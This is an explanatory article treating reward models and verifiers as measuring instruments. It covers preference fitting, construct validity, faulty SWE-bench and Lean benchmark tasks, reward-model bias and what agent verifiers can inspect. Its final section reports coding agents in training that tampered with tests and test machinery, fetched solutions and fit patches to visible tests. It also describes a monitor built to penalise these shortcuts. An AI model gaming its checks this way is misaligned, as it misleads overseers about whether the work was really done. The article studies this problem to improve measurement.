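# Reward models and verifiers as measuring instruments: what they measure, what they leave out, and how to document their scope

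## What reward models and verifiers are, and in what sense they measure

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. It is usually trained on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. A verifier is an automatic check that an answer meets a stated criterion, such as matching an answer key or passing a set of software tests. Developers of large language models use both to score text. They train models on the scores, use them to pick one answer out of many, and publish average scores as evidence of a model's ability.

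The model whose answers are scored is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. In each round of training, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model or verifier scores each one, and a small change to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One common rule for that change, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives each answer's weight as its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers to an algebra problem pass (score 1) and six fail (score 0), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failing one about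 −0.58. If all eight pass, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Because an answer's quality affects this calculation only through its score, an answer that passes by mistake gets the same +1.73 as one that passes correctly.

### From human preferences to automatic checks

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores, since the model can score far more answers than anyone has time to read. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) dates the use of reward models in training language models to around 2022.

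When a task has a checkable answer, developers can replace the learned reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a reference or runs the generated code against tests. Gupta and Joshi trace the name of this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to the open training recipe Tülu 3, and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making it popular. Most open reasoning models are now trained with it. The reward is easy to compute and needs no human annotation, and many researchers assumed that it would be hard for a policy to game.

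Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems with known answers, and that checking only the final result does little to help find the step that went wrong. Learned reward models have therefore stayed in use. As developers extend RLVR from mathematics and code to medicine and open-ended writing, the checks increasingly rely on language models' judgement, so verifiers and learned reward models have partly merged. Many papers also call a learned reward model a "verifier".

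### Fitting a reward model to pairs

The usual way to fit a reward model goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, of which people's choices are a noisy reflection. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the version for language models. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A is then

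P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that returns a single number, and adjust the parameters so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the chosen answer.

Suppose a reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a person prefers A. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is 0.20 and the correction is small. If the annotator chose B, the penalty is 1.70, and the correction moves the two scores towards each other and is about four and a half times as large.

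Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.5, the probability at 0.82, and the penalty unchanged. Since both answers in a training pair belong to the same prompt, the model could add a different constant for every prompt and fit the data equally well. So if the answers to another prompt score 7.0 and 6.5, those scores don't show that either is better than A, which scored 2.0. Nobody compared them with A, and nothing in the fitting procedure puts the two prompts' scores on a common scale. In practice, one network produces all the scores and the constants it adds will not be arbitrary, but no training signal makes them correct.

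Pairs also leave out information. Annotators often say how strongly they prefer an answer, but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to keep only which answer they preferred. For Llama 2, Meta added a term for the strength of the preference to the penalty, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. A difference of 1.5 therefore reflects how predictably people choose A, not necessarily how much better A is. A trivial advantage that everyone notices can produce a larger difference than an important one that half the annotators miss.

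### The kinds of verifier

Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by what they compare an answer with. An answer matcher extracts the final answer from the text, normalises it and tests whether it equals a reference, using string rules, numeric tolerance or symbolic algebra. This is tricky because a string comparison may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different even though they are the same number.

Other verifiers execute code. A test suite runs the policy's program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. A proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, tests whether each step of a proof follows from the rules. This is about as strict as automatic checking gets, but it covers only the formal statement, which may not express the problem the mathematician had in mind.

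The remaining family consists of language models acting as judges. A judge may score one answer at a time, compare two or rank a list, with or without a reference answer. Some judges are given a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, while others get only general instructions. Lambert reproduces the judge prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation. It contains instructions to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the answers' length and order. A judge may not follow such instructions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) cites experiments in which language models often applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

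For all these families, it makes sense to treat the reward model or verifier as one instrument together with its configuration, prompts, answer extraction and reference answers. The settings matter as much as the choice of software. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi report, two configurations of the same mathematics library disagreed on 49.9% of a set of rewritten correct answers.

### In what sense a score is a measurement

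Strictly speaking, some of these scores are not measurements. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012), the standard dictionary of measurement terms, defines measurement as obtaining, by experiment, values that can reasonably be attributed to a quantity. It excludes properties that have no magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample. A single pass or fail seems closer to a colour than to a length. The vocabulary's term "verification" fits it better, since that means providing objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements. Counting does qualify as measurement, so the share of a thousand answers that pass is a quantity even if a single verdict is not.

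Reward-model scores do not fit neatly into the categories of metrology. Its vocabulary includes ordinal quantities, such as Rockwell hardness, which can be ranked but whose differences have no physical meaning. The difference between two Bradley-Terry scores for the same prompt does have a meaning, because it corresponds to the odds that one response is preferred to the other. Across prompts, however, even ranking the scores lacks support.

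The social sciences offer a closer model because they have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the social sciences' measurement methods to computer science. It separates the construct, the abstract thing of interest, from its operationalization, the procedure that infers the construct from observable things. Even measuring a person's height requires deciding whether hair and shoes count, and whether standing height is the relevant figure for someone who uses a wheelchair.

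The target property of a reward model or verifier is what the designer wants the score to reflect, such as "the bug is fixed". The criterion is what the instrument checks, such as "these 14 tests pass". A specification error is a gap between the target property and the criterion, and it remains even if the instrument checks the criterion perfectly. A verifier error is a wrong verdict on the criterion, as when a test times out on a correct program.

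Jacobs and Wallach describe a case from American health care that shows a specification error alone can do serious damage. Hospitals wanted to enrol the patients with the greatest care needs in a special programme, but many of the models that chose the patients predicted future care costs instead. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and in one model that researchers analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, because costs depend on access to care as well as need.

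Social scientists use the term construct validity for how accurately a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. Reliability is easier to achieve, since it requires only that the same input get the same score on another day. A judge that always awards an extra point for length can be perfectly reliable without being a valid measure of answer quality.

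No single test establishes validity, and Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is always a matter of degree. They list seven aspects of it, several of which carry over directly to a test suite used as a reward:

- Content validity: do the tests cover everything that "fixed" means, or only the case in the bug report?
- Convergent validity: do the verdicts agree with other trusted measures of the same thing, such as an experienced reviewer's opinion?
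- Discriminant validity: do the scores also follow something they should not, such as the coding style the test author had in mind?
- Predictive validity: do patches that pass cause fewer complaints later, although complaints play no part in the score?

Most of the early evidence for language-model judges was convergent, meaning that their scores correlated with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this evidence can be no better than the ratings. Their example is SummEval, a standard set of human judgements about summaries. Its annotators compared five summaries at once and rated each from 1 to 5 on fluency, among other qualities. Later studies validated judges against those ratings but had the judges score one summary at a time or compare two, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. One study gave the judge no definition of fluency. When the two sets of scores correlate,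 it is therefore unclear which property they share.

Validity matters even when a reward is used only as a training signal. A crude score can improve a model, so a reward can be useful without being accurate. But "useful" presupposes some property that the developer wanted to improve, and once the developer names that property, we can ask whether the reward measures it. Metrology also ties validation to purpose. The JCGM vocabulary defines validation as verification against requirements that are adequate for an intended use, and it notes that not every verification is a validation.

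### What a data sheet states

A buyer of a laboratory thermometer expects a data sheet that gives the quantity measured, the range, the conditions of use and the uncertainty. The vocabulary defines each of these and two other properties that matter for reward models and verifiers. The right-hand column gives the nearest counterpart of each.

| Property of a physical instrument | Meaning, after JCGM | Counterpart for a reward model or verifier |
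|---|---|---|
| Measurand | The quantity one intends to measure | The target property, with the criterion that stands in for it |
| Measuring interval | The values the instrument can measure with a specified uncertainty | The tasks, difficulty levels and kinds of answer on which someone has checked it |
| Rated operating conditions | What must hold for the instrument to perform as designed | Prompt template, answer format, software version, time limits |
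| Selectivity | Independence from other quantities in the sample | Indifference to length, tone or formatting |
| Stability | Constancy of the instrument's properties over time | The period, and the range of policies, for which the stated error rates hold |
| Instrumental uncertainty | The uncertainty that comes from the instrument itself | The shares of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected |

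Specification error also roughly parallels what metrologists call definitional uncertainty. NPL India, the country's national measurement laboratory, defines this in its glossary as the part of the uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the measurand. "The bug is fixed" leaves a good deal undefined, and better tests can't settle what the phrase was supposed to include.

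Reward models and verifiers differ from ordinary measuring instruments in one important way, which is that a policy trained against them adapts to them. JCGM does allow for measurements that disturb their object. For example, a voltmeter draws current and so lowers the voltage of the battery under test, and the user applies a correction. Unlike the battery, a policy in training changes over thousands of updates in whatever direction raises the reading, including directions that leave the target property unchanged. Researchers call this outcome reward hacking, and a thermometer's data sheet does not cover anything like it.

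### The measurement cut

The measurement cut is the line between what can change a score and what cannot. The phrase is a convenient label, not an established term in machine learning or metrology. We can find out which side of the cut something lies on by varying it, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the score could change.

Suppose a coding assistant receives a reward of 1 if 14 tests pass. The reward depends on the behaviour of the functions those tests call, but not on whether the code is readable or whether the assistant deleted a file that no test touches. An answer matcher checks only one extracted string, so faulty reasoning before a correct number doesn't affect the score. A learned reward model takes the whole answer as input, so any word can change the score, including words that have nothing to do with quality.

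A choice of what to measure can leave out properties that matter or include ones that don't. Jacobs and Wallach's standard of substantive validity covers both errors. It requires a measure to incorporate the observable properties thought to relate to the construct, and only those.

For learned models, it is also useful to know what the training labels depended on. In Lambert's account, an outcome reward model is trained on a label that depends only on the final answer, and developers copy that label to every token of the solution. The reasoning is part of the input and can affect the score, but when a solution reaches the right answer through a mistake, every token is still labeled "correct". A process reward model is trained on a separate label for each step, so a mistake can count against the solution even when the final answer is right.

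### Training, selection and evaluation

Scores have three main uses. In training, they determine how the policy's parameters change. In selection, the policy stays fixed and writes several answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In evaluation, someone averages the scores and reports the result as a fact about the model. Developers also use scores to filter training examples, which counts as a training use because the examples they keep can shape the next model.

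A Bradley-Terry reward model is trained to compare answers to the same prompt, so its scores can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. This constant doesn't affect selection, which compares answers to a single prompt. It also cancels in GRPO training, which subtracts the group's mean score, and in evaluations that compare two models' average scores on the same prompts. It is not safe to compare averages from two different sets of prompts, or to accept every answer that scores above 3, because both treat the scale as if it had a fixed zero. The 0 and 1 from a matcher or test suite keep their meaning from prompt to prompt, but how well a 1 indicates the target property still depends on how closely each prompt's criterion follows that property.

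## Naming the property the score is meant to measure

The first step in documenting a reward model or verifier is to write its target property in one sentence and its criterion in another. In the earlier bug-fix example, the property is "the bug is fixed" and the criterion is "these 14 tests pass". The next step is to add a list below them of cases where only one of the two sentences is true. Some patches fix the bug but fail a test, perhaps because the test calls a function by a name that isn't in the bug report. Others pass all 14 tests but leave the bug in place for inputs that the tests don't cover.

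The target sentence also determines what counts as an error. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct answer that rests on flawed steps. A verifier that accepts that answer is right if the target is a correct final answer, but its verdict is a false positive if the target is valid reasoning.

### Why a better judge fixes only verifier errors

Suppose a policy writes 100 patches, of which 60 fix the bug. If the 14 tests ran flawlessly, 50 of the good patches and 8 of the 40 bad ones would pass. But the testing machine is overloaded, and 5 of those 50 good patches time out, so only 45 good patches pass. In total, 23 patches get the wrong score, 15 good ones that failed and 8 bad ones that passed. A faster machine would remove the 5 timeouts, which are verifier errors. The other 18 are specification errors, which would remain because those patches get the wrong score even when the tests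 run correctly.

In practice, if a perfect check of the written criterion would give the same wrong score, someone needs to rewrite the criterion.

The same reasoning applies to a language model that grades answers against a rubric. A more capable judge may apply the rubric more accurately, but the more closely it follows the rubric, the more reliably it ignores whatever the rubric's author left out. Gupta and Joshi draw this conclusion from an experiment in which judges that did not see the rubric still preferred the original model's answers to those of a model trained with a strong judge. Changing the rubric can make a difference. They also report an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues in which a policy trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written with them.

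### Checking tests against instructions

Many coding tasks come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. The description of the problem becomes the instruction, and the tests the developers wrote for their own change become the criterion. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) builds training tasks for Alibaba's Qwen models this way. It requires each test script to fail on the original code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. This confirms that the tests can distinguish one broken program from one repaired program. They might still reject a different valid repair, or check for something the instruction doesn't mention.

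The team therefore splits the problem in two. Instruction clarity is whether the instruction says enough about the intended task. Instruction-test alignment is whether the tests check what the instruction asks for. A task can fail on either count even if every test runs perfectly:

- One instruction reads only "do-while loop", but the tests also require support for a bitwise AND operator.
- Another instruction refers the reader to a private Slack channel for the details.
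- A third describes a package that fails to import when an optional library is missing, but the tests check unrelated plasma physics calculations.
- A fourth asks for code to delete a dataset, and the tests expect an output message that includes the original developer's typing error.

The Qwen team built a judge to find such tasks at scale, using a language model that can explore the project, read the tests and run commands. The judge rates clarity on a four-point scale and classifies the tests as matching the instruction, stricter than it or more lenient. The team ran the judge several times per task, took a majority vote and compared the results with human annotations.

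In the table below, precision is the share of tasks the judge labeled clear (or aligned) that the annotators labeled the same way. Recall is the share of tasks the annotators labeled clear (or aligned) that the judge labeled the same way. All three versions use Qwen-Max and three votes.

| Version of the judge | Clarity: precision / recall | Alignment: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
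| With worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| With examples and the developers' fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Alignment is harder to judge because it depends on what the tests cover, which the judge must infer from the source code. Even when the judge could consult the developers' fix, about a quarter of the tasks it called aligned were not, according to the annotators. The sample also seems small. Every recall figure for alignment is a multiple of 1/47, which suggests 47 aligned tasks, so the rise from 78.7% to 87.2% would be four tasks.

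The team used the judge to filter its training tasks, then trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model on the remaining tasks with reinforcement learning. Scores on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, were higher than with unfiltered tasks, while scores on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same. Bad tasks were also much more common among those a model never solved, so a task that looks very hard may simply be faulty. These results are encouraging, but they come from one model's training curves, and SWE-bench Pro itself contains many faulty tasks. The filter also doesn't catch patches that pass by illegitimate means, so the team built a separate behaviour monitor for those.

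### How many benchmark tasks are faulty

SWE-bench gives a model a description of a problem in a real Python project and runs hidden tests on the model's patch. In 2024, OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, but many faults remained in those 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch does not need. For example, the tests for one problem from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the problem description.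 In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that was not in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that its model found difficult, so the 59.4% error rate applies only to that sample. By OpenAI's count, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%, are faulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that roughly 5% to 10% are invalid. Part of the difference may come from what each group counted as a fault. Epoch AI notes that its figure would be closer to 5% under a looser standard, or one that relied more on experts' knowledge of a project's conventions. A good target sentence should therefore say how much the policy has to infer.

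These faults can raise scores as well as lower them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning contained details from the project's release notes. A model that has seen the project's later history can pass such a test when an equally good programmer who hasn't seen it fails, so the score measures memory as well as programming ability.

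OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Unflagged tasks did not get this deeper review, so the true share could be higher.

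The best score on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these passes may come from tests that cover too little of the requested feature and so accept incomplete work. Such faults are easy to overlook because nobody complains when a patch passes. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

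Between the audits, OpenAI also renamed "wide tests" to "underspecified prompts", which puts the blame on the instruction instead of the tests. Either label is defensible, because the fault is a mismatch between the instruction and the tests. A developer can fix it by adding the missing requirement to the instruction or by removing the test.

### What a proof checker certifies

Proof checkers make verifier errors rare, but they check a proof only against the formal statement. Someone first has to translate the problem from ordinary mathematical language into that statement, and Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, can't verify whether the translation is faithful.

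Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used collections of Lean problems. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the formal version contains only the inequality. A model can therefore get full marks without finding the equality cases. Lean's conventions cause other faults. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied exactly from a textbook can change meaning.

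In an earlier version of another problem, the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof was enough. Mistakes can also make a statement false, so that no valid proof exists and even a perfect mathematician would score zero. In the audit, correcting subsets of the problems showed that faults had inflated some reported scores and deflated others.

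The automatic checks produced 4,833 findings across 13 benchmark versions containing about 10,000 problems in total. Of these findings, 398 came with mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem. These numbers don't give an error rate, since the versions overlap and some of the other findings are false alarms. The checks also can't establish whether a statement captures what the mathematician meant.

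Verifier errors still occur. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean could make it report success for a proof that the kernel had not properly checked, and it affected at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Lean's developers fixed the bug with an update, but finding a bad translation requires someone who understands the mathematics to compare it with the original. Automating the translation adds another source of error. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into Lean before proving them. Its precision is 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

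### Whose preferences a reward model predicts

Developers often want a reward model to favour answers that are, for example, helpful and harmless. The criterion is narrower than that. It is that certain people, following certain instructions, would probably choose this answer over another answer to the same prompt. Because another group with other instructions might have chosen differently, the criterion sentence should identify the people and describe their instructions, including what to do when the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one.

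A reward model makes a verifier error when it wrongly predicts which answer the labellers chose. If the labellers themselves chose a charming answer over a more helpful one, that is a specification error, and a more accurate reward model would only reproduce their choice more reliably.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, offer a way to estimate which features a reward model actually rewards. They used Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, which contains 160,800 pairs of dialogues with a human choice in each. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every dialogue for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the two target features, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were ones that a reward model might learn to reward by accident. The researchers then fitted a linear regression to the reward scores:

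reward = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error

Each f is 1 if the dialogue has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each β estimates how many points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same. Each pair has its own α, which absorbs the arbitrary constant that a Bradley-Terry model can add for each prompt.

The researchers compared two small open reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained with hh-rlhf and an earlier one trained without it. The estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore moved the rewards towards the target, but the estimate for eloquence was still about two-fifths of that for harmlessness. These estimates show associations and don't prove cause, since a feature outside the 19 could explain some of them. They also depend on another language model's labels, some of which changed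 with a different labeller.

The later reward model still scored the rejected dialogue higher in 26% of pairs. These are verifier errors when measured against the recorded human choices, but those choices may not always be a reliable guide to the two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice in only 34% of the pairs that both reward models got wrong, compared with 86% of the pairs both got right. Its labels also showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness for 73% of all pairs. Some human choices may have been close to arbitrary, or may have reflected something other than the target features. To find out which, someone would have to recheck the disputed pairs against the labellers' instructions.

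### What a high benchmark rank leaves out

The usual test of a reward model is RewardBench, which measures how often the model scores the better of two answers higher. A high rank is weak evidence about properties the benchmark barely covers. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, including 16 dedicated reward models, for social bias and looked closely at five that do well on RewardBench. One of their tests, based on the StereoSet dataset, uses two continuations of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it.

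Skywork-8B, one of the five, looks neutral overall, preferring the anti-stereotypical continuation in 49% of pairs, because opposite tendencies in different categories nearly cancel out. Converting the study's log-odds to percentages gives 60% for religion and 57% for race, but 42% for occupation and 36% for gender. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 significantly preferred occupational ones, while none significantly preferred the reverse in either category.

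Among the 24 models with RewardBench scores, those with higher scores tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, with rank correlations of 0.56 for race and 0.52 for religion. For gender, the correlation was −0.37 and not statistically significant. The correlations for race and religion came largely from differences between families of base models, so they don't show that improving a model's benchmark score makes it less biased.

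"Avoids stereotypes" is also an incomplete target. Another of the five, InternLM2-7B, avoided stereotypes more than the other four, but it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the prompt included an explicit instruction to continue the text, its preference for anti-stereotypical continuations fell from 59% to 45%. So the criterion sentence needs to include the scoring prompt as well as the labellers' instructions. The study used English data and did not train any policy on these rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the bias would reach a finished model.

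### Two worked examples

The table below applies the method to a test suite and a reward model. The test suite, from SWE-bench Verified, checks `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The developers' pull request fixed three problems with the function, but the task description mentions only a missing zero root. The target sentence for the reward model, the later OpenAssistant one, includes a rule for conflicts between helpfulness and harm, which the designer has to choose. A finished document would also quote the labellers' instructions in full.

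| | SymPy test suite | OpenAssistant reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Target property | The patch makes `nthroot_mod` return the missing zero root and breaks nothing else. | The answer helps the user without causing harm, and where the two conflict, avoiding harm comes first. |
| Criterion | The patched library passes the tests for all three problems and the existing regression tests. | The people who labelled hh-rlhf, following their instructions, would choose this answer over another answer to the same prompt. |
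| Meets the target but not the criterion | A patch that restores the zero root but leaves the other two problems alone. | A plain, safe answer that labellers passed over for a more eloquent one. |
| Meets the criterion but not the target | A patch that works for the numbers in the tests and fails for others. | A harmful answer that labellers chose because it was more helpful. |
| Verifier error, to record separately | A correct patch fails because of the testing environment. | The scores contradict the labellers' choice, as in 26% of the pairs that Revel and colleagues tested. |

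## Listing what the instrument can and cannot inspect

Once the target and the criterion are written down, the next step is to list the places where something relevant to the target could happen and record whether an event in each place can change the score. Each place is called a locus (plural loci). This inventory matters most for agents, which are models that run commands and use tools over many steps. Seven loci cover most agent tasks: the final answer, the written reasoning, the sequence of actions, the final state of the environment, the internal structure of files, effects outside the sandbox (the closed-off computer environment where the agent is supposed to work), and other people.

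### Changing one locus at a time

An evaluator can save everything the instrument needs to score a finished run, change one locus in a copy, and score both versions. The table below shows this procedure for the earlier coding assistant and its 14 tests.

| Locus | Change, with everything else left alone | Could the score change? |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The closing message says the bug is still there. | No |
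| Written reasoning | Unrelated text replaces the reasoning. | No |
| Sequence of actions | The assistant looks up the published fix before writing the same patch. | No |
| Final state of the environment | One file loses its repair. | Yes, if any of the 14 tests runs that code |
| Internal structure of files | The patch behaves the same, but nobody can follow the code. | No |
| Effects outside the sandbox | The assistant also uploads the code to a public website. | No |
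| Other people | The assistant also sends the project's maintainer forty needless questions. | No |

Tests of outside effects need simulated services or edited records of a run, because nobody should have to upload private code just to fill in a table.

A change in the score proves that the locus is inside the measurement cut. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the locus is outside it, because the tester may have picked a change that happens not to matter. For example, renaming a variable leaves all 14 tests passing, but deleting the line that uses it may make some fail. It helps to try several changes that would matter to someone who cares about the target property.

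Tracing the data can give a firmer answer. If the scoring program receives only the patched repository, it cannot inspect the reasoning, and no trials are needed. Language-model judges are harder to test because they often receive a long record of the run and their scores vary between repeated readings. The tester should first score the unchanged copy several times to measure that variation. Detecting rare effects also takes many trials. If altering the reasoning changes the verdict in 1% of runs, a test of 300 runs will miss the effect about 5% of the time.

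Some loci affect the score only through another locus. An assistant's reasoning affects the results of the 14 tests by shaping the patch, but the tests never receive the reasoning itself. The inventory should record the reasoning as "indirect", since training can still change it.

### What a verifier loses when files become text

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares verifiers that had different access to the same work. Its dataset, BankerVerifierBench, contains 24 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a merger model in a spreadsheet. Agents attempted each task once. Each task has a rubric of 67 to 128 yes-or-no criteria, 2,464 in total. Two practising bankers independently checked the original files against every criterion. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The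 agents' work met 66.3% of the criteria.

The researchers ran four verifiers on these criteria, then repeated the comparison on OpenClaw, an internal set of 396 criteria about personal errands such as managing a calendar and sending messages. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts and the cost of one pass over 24 tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model.

| Verifier | What it can inspect | Banking: errors, cost | OpenClaw: errors, cost |
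|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | The record of the agent's messages and tool calls | 11.1%, $80.92 | 7.6%, $1.43 |
| Archipelago | A list of changed files and the text extracted from them | 10.3%, $46.73 | 21.8%, $1.53 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, through a fixed series of steps and its own tools | 18.5%, $53.25 | 19.8%, $12.12 |
| Gandalf | The original files, with the software and tools of the agent's environment | 9.2%, $9.81 | 5.3%, $7.68 |

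The researchers designed Gandalf, which is itself an agent. It chooses which files to open and which checks to run for each criterion.

The study's main accuracy measure is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on the unmet criteria into one number between 0 and 1. On the banking tasks, Gandalf scored 0.864 and Archipelago 0.852. On OpenClaw, Gandalf scored 0.955, AutoRubric 0.934, Archipelago 0.842 and Agent-as-a-Judge 0.827. As a baseline, a verifier that called every OpenClaw criterion unmet would score 0.747, the same score Agent-as-a-Judge got when it ran on the smaller model GPT-5.4-Mini.

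Extracting text from a spreadsheet discards the formulas' structure, the layout and the references between files. A total typed in by hand and one calculated by the spreadsheet can produce the same text, but only the calculated one updates when an assumption changes. Dücker and colleagues count six of the nine kinds of check in the banking rubrics as dependent on such properties.

Even so, Archipelago made only slightly more errors than Gandalf on the banking tasks, and it was a little better at tracing values between files. The extracted text evidently contained most of the information needed to apply these rubrics. The largest gap was on checks of dates and the order of periods, where Archipelago was wrong 14.1% of the time and Gandalf 7.0%.

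Flattening reduced accuracy much more on OpenClaw, where a criterion may depend on whether the agent sent a message or created an event. That evidence is in the state of the messaging or calendar service, and a snapshot of documents may not contain it. Archipelago's error rate and F1 score together imply that it rejected about half of the criteria that the agents had met and accepted about 3% of the unmet ones. AutoRubric did better because a sent message leaves a tool call in the record. The same arithmetic suggests that it erred toward leniency, accepting about 10% of the unmet criteria and rejecting about 4% of the met ones. An instrument that cannot inspect a locus of evidence can therefore be too harsh or too lenient, and the inventory should record which, if anyone has checked.

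More access does not always help. In a separate experiment, switching Gandalf's connection to the environment's specialised data tools on or off barely changed its F1 score. One likely reason is that the agents had already saved the data they retrieved in the folder Gandalf inspects.

These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of access. With GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, Gandalf's lead over Archipelago on the banking tasks grew from 0.012 to 0.141, although the files were the same. The study also didn't train any policy on the verdicts.

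### What tests of the final repository leave out

For coding tasks, *The Verification Horizon* notes that the tests check only the final state of the repository, so they can show that a patch passes but not how the agent produced it. The Qwen team reviewed the recorded runs of a Qwen-Turbo model on its training tasks and looked for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. Of these runs, 60.0% passed.

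| Behaviour | Share of runs | Share of those runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the machinery that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the patch to tests the agent could read | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Writing the patch around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
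| Looking up the fix in an outside source | 7.0% | 61.7% |

The team had already blocked some easy shortcuts by deleting later changes from the repositories' histories and cutting off the network for tasks that didn't need it. The team takes the table as evidence that this worked, because only the two ways of fetching an answer are associated with an above-average pass rate. That may be right, but agents may also tamper mostly on tasks they can't solve, which would lower the pass rate for those runs even if tampering helped. The tests gave every passing run the same reward, whatever the agent had done along the way.

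The team added a monitor to the training so that the sequence of actions would be measured too. The monitor logs each run's commands, network access, file edits and use of version control, checks them against a list of high-risk patterns, and penalizes matches. A reviewing agent periodically reads a sample of recent runs, and the team adds new shortcuts that recur to the list.

The team then used three SWE-bench benchmarks to compare models trained with and without the monitor. They called a passing run "hacked" if it triggered the monitor and "clean" if it didn't.

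| Average over three benchmarks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked passes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Clean passes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes (the sum) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor scores nearly eight percentage points higher on the tests, and about twelve points higher on SWE-bench Verified alone, so someone who saw only the test results would prefer it.

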